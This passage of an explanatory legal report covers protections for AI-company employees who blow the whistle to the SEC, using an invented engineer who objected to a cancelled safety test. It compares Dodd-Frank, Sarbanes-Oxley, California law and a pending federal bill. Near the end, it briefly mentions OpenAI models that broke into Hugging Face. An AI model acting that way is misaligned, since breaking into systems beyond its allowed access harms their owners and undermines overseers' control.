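The advantage of filing anonymously through a lawyer is much smaller when the alternative is a confidential filing, because the company sees the same SEC letter either way. A leak from the SEC is a real risk, but someone on a small team is probably in more danger from a manager who remembers who objected.

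An engineer could also mail the SEC an unsigned letter without hiring anyone. If the letter were worded carefully, the company would have no more evidence of who sent it than it would from a lawyer's report, and no law firm would hold a copy of the engineer's passport. The engineer would give up any award and the program's stronger confidentiality, and would have nobody to tell them that the launch file was a safer source than the memo. That advice may be the lawyer's most protective service, and someone filing under their own name can hire a lawyer for it too.

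An employer can guess who reported it to the SEC. *Fifth Circuit* (2014), from Kohn's own firm, KKC, describes how Halliburton inferred from the SEC's notice that Menendez had made the report. But nobody can say how often employers guess the identity of people who file anonymously.

Kohn's advice was good for the people who reported OpenAI's contracts because so many others had the same documents. For the engineer who objected to the cancellation and opened the memo, it is good only in that most other routes are worse. Before filing, the engineer and the lawyer should list everyone who could have told the SEC the same thing and mark those who had objected. If the list has only five names and the lawyer can't find a truthful way to make it longer, the engineer should assume the company will guess who the source is when deciding whether to report.

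## If the employer guesses: legal protection for someone who filed anonymously

An employer that correctly guesses who reported it to the SEC still can't lawfully punish that person for reporting. But a whistleblower who sues for retaliation normally has to prove that the employer knew they had made the report. If a company fires an engineer who filed anonymously and says it didn't know who went to the SEC, the engineer's efforts to stay anonymous support its defense.

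### When suspicion is enough

The leading decision on this problem is *Reich v. Hoy Shoe Company, Inc* (1994), a workplace-safety case from the Eighth Circuit. Anita Godsey operated a molding machine at a sandal company. In 1990 she complained about a chemical spray to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. An OSHA inspector told the company's president that an employee had complained, but refused to say who. The president said he thought it was a woman who had raised similar complaints before. Three days after the inspection, his son dismissed Godsey for lateness and told her she was crazy if she thought his father didn't know what was going on in the factory.

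The company had never disciplined anyone else under its attendance policy, though some of Godsey's colleagues had records as bad as hers or worse. A trial judge rejected the case because the Labor Department hadn't shown that the company actually knew who had complained. The Eighth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Missouri and several nearby states, reversed. It held that the Labor Department could prove its case by showing that the company knew someone had complained, suspected Godsey, and acted on that suspicion. The ruling allowed the case to continue but didn't establish that she should win.

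The judges thought it would be strange to protect employees an employer had identified for certain but not those it only suspected. They also cited an earlier case in which a company dismissed three people because it couldn't tell which of them had gone to OSHA. The trial court in that case ruled that all three dismissals were illegal. An AI company that dismissed both people who objected to the cancelled safety test would be doing something very similar.

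Trial judges in Washington state and Pennsylvania have since relied on the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, though those were also workplace-safety cases. For securities whistleblowers, the answer depends on which law they use. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's accounting fraud, Labor Department rules cover an employer that "knew or suspected" that the employee had made a report. The Ninth Circuit used similar wording in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), but the two in-house lawyers in that case had reported possible shareholder fraud to the company's general counsel, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a mere guess.

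The Dodd-Frank Act has no equivalent rule, and no appeals court appears to have directly decided whether an employer's suspicion is enough under it. The engineer would have a strong argument that it is. Congress allowed anonymous reports in the same section that bans retaliation, and it would make little sense for people to lose protection from retaliation because they reported anonymously.

It is harder to prove what a manager suspected. Godsey could cite the president's remark to the inspector, the son's remark to her, and her colleagues' attendance records. The engineer should write down and date any similar comments, such as a manager asking who has been talking to the SEC, and keep the notes at home. A careful company may leave no such evidence, and may have a plausible reason to include the engineer in a round of layoffs.

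### Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Private and listed companies | Listed companies, many of their subsidiaries, and some contractors |
| Report required | A written report to the SEC before the retaliation | A report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| Where to start | Federal court | The Labor Department |
| Deadline | Three to six years, depending on how courts read it | 180 days |
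| Lost pay | Double | Single |
| Emotional distress | No damages | Damages available |
| Arbitration agreements | Courts often enforce them | Employers can't enforce those signed before the dispute |

The first requirement in the Dodd-Frank column comes from *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, told senior managers about suspected securities violations but did not tell the SEC, and the company dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect people who complain only to their employer.

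The SEC changed its rules in 2020 to match this decision and added that the report must be in writing. In the invented example, the lawyer phoned the SEC on January 12, 2027, and filed the report on January 14. If the company had fired the engineer on January 13, Dodd-Frank would not have applied. Someone who mailed an unsigned letter might meet the requirement too, but would have trouble proving that they wrote it.

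In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court also explained that someone who has reported both to the SEC and internally can sue under Dodd-Frank for retaliation over the internal report, even if the employer doesn't know about the SEC report. The engineer's objection to the cancelled test makes them an obvious suspect, but it may also give them a claim that doesn't depend on whether the company guessed they had gone to the SEC.

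This works only if another law within the SEC's jurisdiction requires or protects the internal report. At Anthropic or another listed developer, Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff who tell a supervisor about conduct they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Sarbanes-Oxley generally doesn't protect staff at a private developer, so the engineer would probably have to prove that managers suspected a report to the SEC.

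Congress and the courts have widened Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. In 2010 Congress extended the law to subsidiaries, which should help staff at Google DeepMind. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the law also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Lower courts have often read that decision narrowly, so a private AI developer's employees probably aren't covered just because it sells software to a listed company.

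Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, said UBS had dismissed him for complaining about pressure to skew his research. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he didn't have to prove the bank meant to retaliate.

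In February 2025, however, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's jury verdict for a second time and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The appeals court thought this too generous, because a report that could have influenced a decision may not have done so. The engineer would therefore need to show that a manager's suspicion played some part in the layoff decision, not just that a suspicious manager attended the meeting.

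A colleague whom the company wrongly suspects has less legal protection. The other person who objected to the cancelled test never reported to the SEC, so under *Digital Realty* they have no Dodd-Frank claim. Sarbanes-Oxley might protect their objection if the company is listed, but at a private company they would have to rely on state law.

### Exposing a whistleblower

An employer can retaliate without dismissing anyone. In Menendez's case, the Fifth Circuit held that Halliburton violated Sarbanes-Oxley when it told his colleagues that he was behind the SEC inquiry. Applying a test from employment discrimination law, the court considered whether exposing him this way might well discourage a reasonable worker from reporting. It found that it would, since his colleagues could be expected to shun him.

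The court rejected Halliburton's argument that Menendez had to show a wrongful motive, and the Supreme Court later rejected the same requirement in *Murray*. Halliburton had only inferred that Menendez was the source, but that did not defeat his claim. However, its general counsel had written the inference down as fact, so the case gives little guidance about a manager who is only 40 percent sure who the source is.

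Menendez received $30,000 for emotional distress and damage to his reputation, almost nine years after Halliburton exposed him. An engineer at a private developer might get less. Dodd-Frank provides for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, so if managers exposed the engineer but kept paying a full salary, the engineer could win and receive almost nothing beyond legal costs.

### Using the filing as evidence

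The submission number, the copy of the tip and the signed Form TCR in the lawyer's records can together prove that the engineer was a whistleblower before the dismissal, even though the SEC never had their name.

The engineer can't use this proof and stay anonymous to the company. The company can't answer a claim about a dismissal without knowing whom it dismissed, and a Dodd-Frank case depends on the SEC report, so the engineer may have to show the company at least part of it. A judge could let the engineer sue under a false name, but courts rarely allow this in employment cases. Private arbitration would keep the case out of public court records but wouldn't hide anything from the company.

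At a listed company, the engineer could bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim based only on the internal objection and not mention the SEC. This might leave the company unsure for a while whether the engineer had gone to the SEC. But the company's lawyers could question the engineer under oath about whether they had reported to anyone else, and the engineer couldn't lie.

An engineer who is sure that managers have already guessed could also have their lawyer write to the company, state that the client reported to the SEC, and warn it not to retaliate. The company could then no longer deny knowing about the report. But the disclosure can't be undone, and it doesn't always prevent retaliation. In the SEC's first retaliation case, in 2014, the investment firm Paradigm Capital Management removed its head trader from his job the day after he told the firm about his report.

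### The deadlines in one case

Suppose SEC investigators contact the AI company in June 2027, five months after the engineer's report. On September 10, a manager tells the engineer that the company is dismissing them and that their last day will be September 30.

The 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley normally runs from the day the engineer learned of the decision, not the last day of work. If the company is listed, the engineer must file a complaint with the Labor Department by March 8, 2028. If they file that day and the department hasn't made a final decision by September 4, 180 days later, they can take the case to federal court.

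The Dodd-Frank deadline is less clear. Congress barred lawsuits brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the key facts, with an absolute limit of 10 years. On a literal reading, either limit can bar the suit, so the engineer has only until September 10, 2030, if they understood at once why the company dismissed them. On a more generous reading, the later date applies, September 10, 2033. The 10-year limit supports the generous reading, because it would be pointless if nobody could sue after six. The engineer should still treat 2030 as the deadline.

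If the engineer earned $400,000 a year and found a job with equal pay after nine months, their lost pay would be $300,000. They could recover that sum under Sarbanes-Oxley, or $600,000 under Dodd-Frank. Neither figure includes unvested shares, which might be worth more than either. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

### California's protections

California law deals with guesses more directly. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose" a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. It covers private companies, and employees generally have three years to sue. This may be the best available claim for an engineer at a private San Francisco AI developer, or for a colleague wrongly suspected of filing.

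Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. The presumption will rarely help people who file anonymously, because the 90 days can end before the employer learns of the report. The engineer's report reached the SEC on January 14, so the 90 days ended on April 14, two months before the company heard from investigators. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar presumption for AI workers, but it would have the same weakness unless the 90 days started when the employer learned of the report.

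SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects certain staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Staff can also report violations of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update people who use it on any investigation.

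California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who designs tests for biological weapons risks probably qualifies, but a colleague in finance who notices a false claim in an investor presentation probably doesn't.

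SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Lying about a cancelled weapons test could therefore violate both SB 53 and securities law. The SEC is a federal authority, so the engineer's single report might qualify for protection under both laws, but it would have to describe the danger as well as the harm to investors.

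### The federal AI bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill that Senator Grassley introduced with five senators from both parties, would go further. The sponsors were concerned about AI companies using NDAs and severance agreements to discourage disclosures to the government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office.

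The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, at private as well as listed companies. They could report three kinds of problem to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

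A reasonable belief would be enough for protection. Employees who won would get their jobs back, double back pay and compensation for other harm. No contract could waive these rights or force employees into arbitration. Unlike the SEC's program, the bill offers no awards.

Under the second category, the engineer could report the reckless training run even if nobody had lied to investors. But Gitau and colleagues warn that the wording about responding appropriately would give employers a ready defense. A company could hold a meeting about the danger, write a memo, start the run anyway, and argue that it had responded. This weakness is real but smaller than they suggest, because the engineer would have to show only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

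Under the bill, an employee must also complain to the Labor Department before going to court, and has only 90 days to do so. That deadline comes from an aviation whistleblower law whose procedures the bill adopts for these complaints. The bill's limits for going to court resemble Dodd-Frank's. If the bill had applied to the September 10 dismissal, the engineer would apparently have had to complain by December 9, 2027.

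As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of this. The Senate bill was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. By mid-October, the defense bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the amendment becomes part of the bill only if Congress adopts it. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also contains whistleblower protections. This Congress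 ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Safety reports without protection

The largest remaining gap in protection is for employees who report dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. An engineer at a private developer in Texas who warns a federal agency about a reckless training run has no clear federal protection if the company has deceived nobody. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. They add that most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

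SB 53 leaves gaps even in California. It measures catastrophic harm by single incidents, so it may not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people one at a time. It also doesn't protect people outside safety roles who report a catastrophic danger. They are protected only if they can point to a violation of law and use the state's general whistleblower statute.

People who test models for outside organizations are also exposed to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues point out that many work under partnerships and are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Even under the federal bill, a developer could probably respond to an unwelcome report by ending a tester's access to its models.

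None of these AI-specific measures clearly protects someone who takes a concern to a journalist or an independent researcher. That matters because much of the expertise in AI safety is outside both government and the companies. Constantin reports that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Until Congress does, an engineer who wants an outside expert's opinion on a dangerous model should ask a lawyer before sharing anything confidential.
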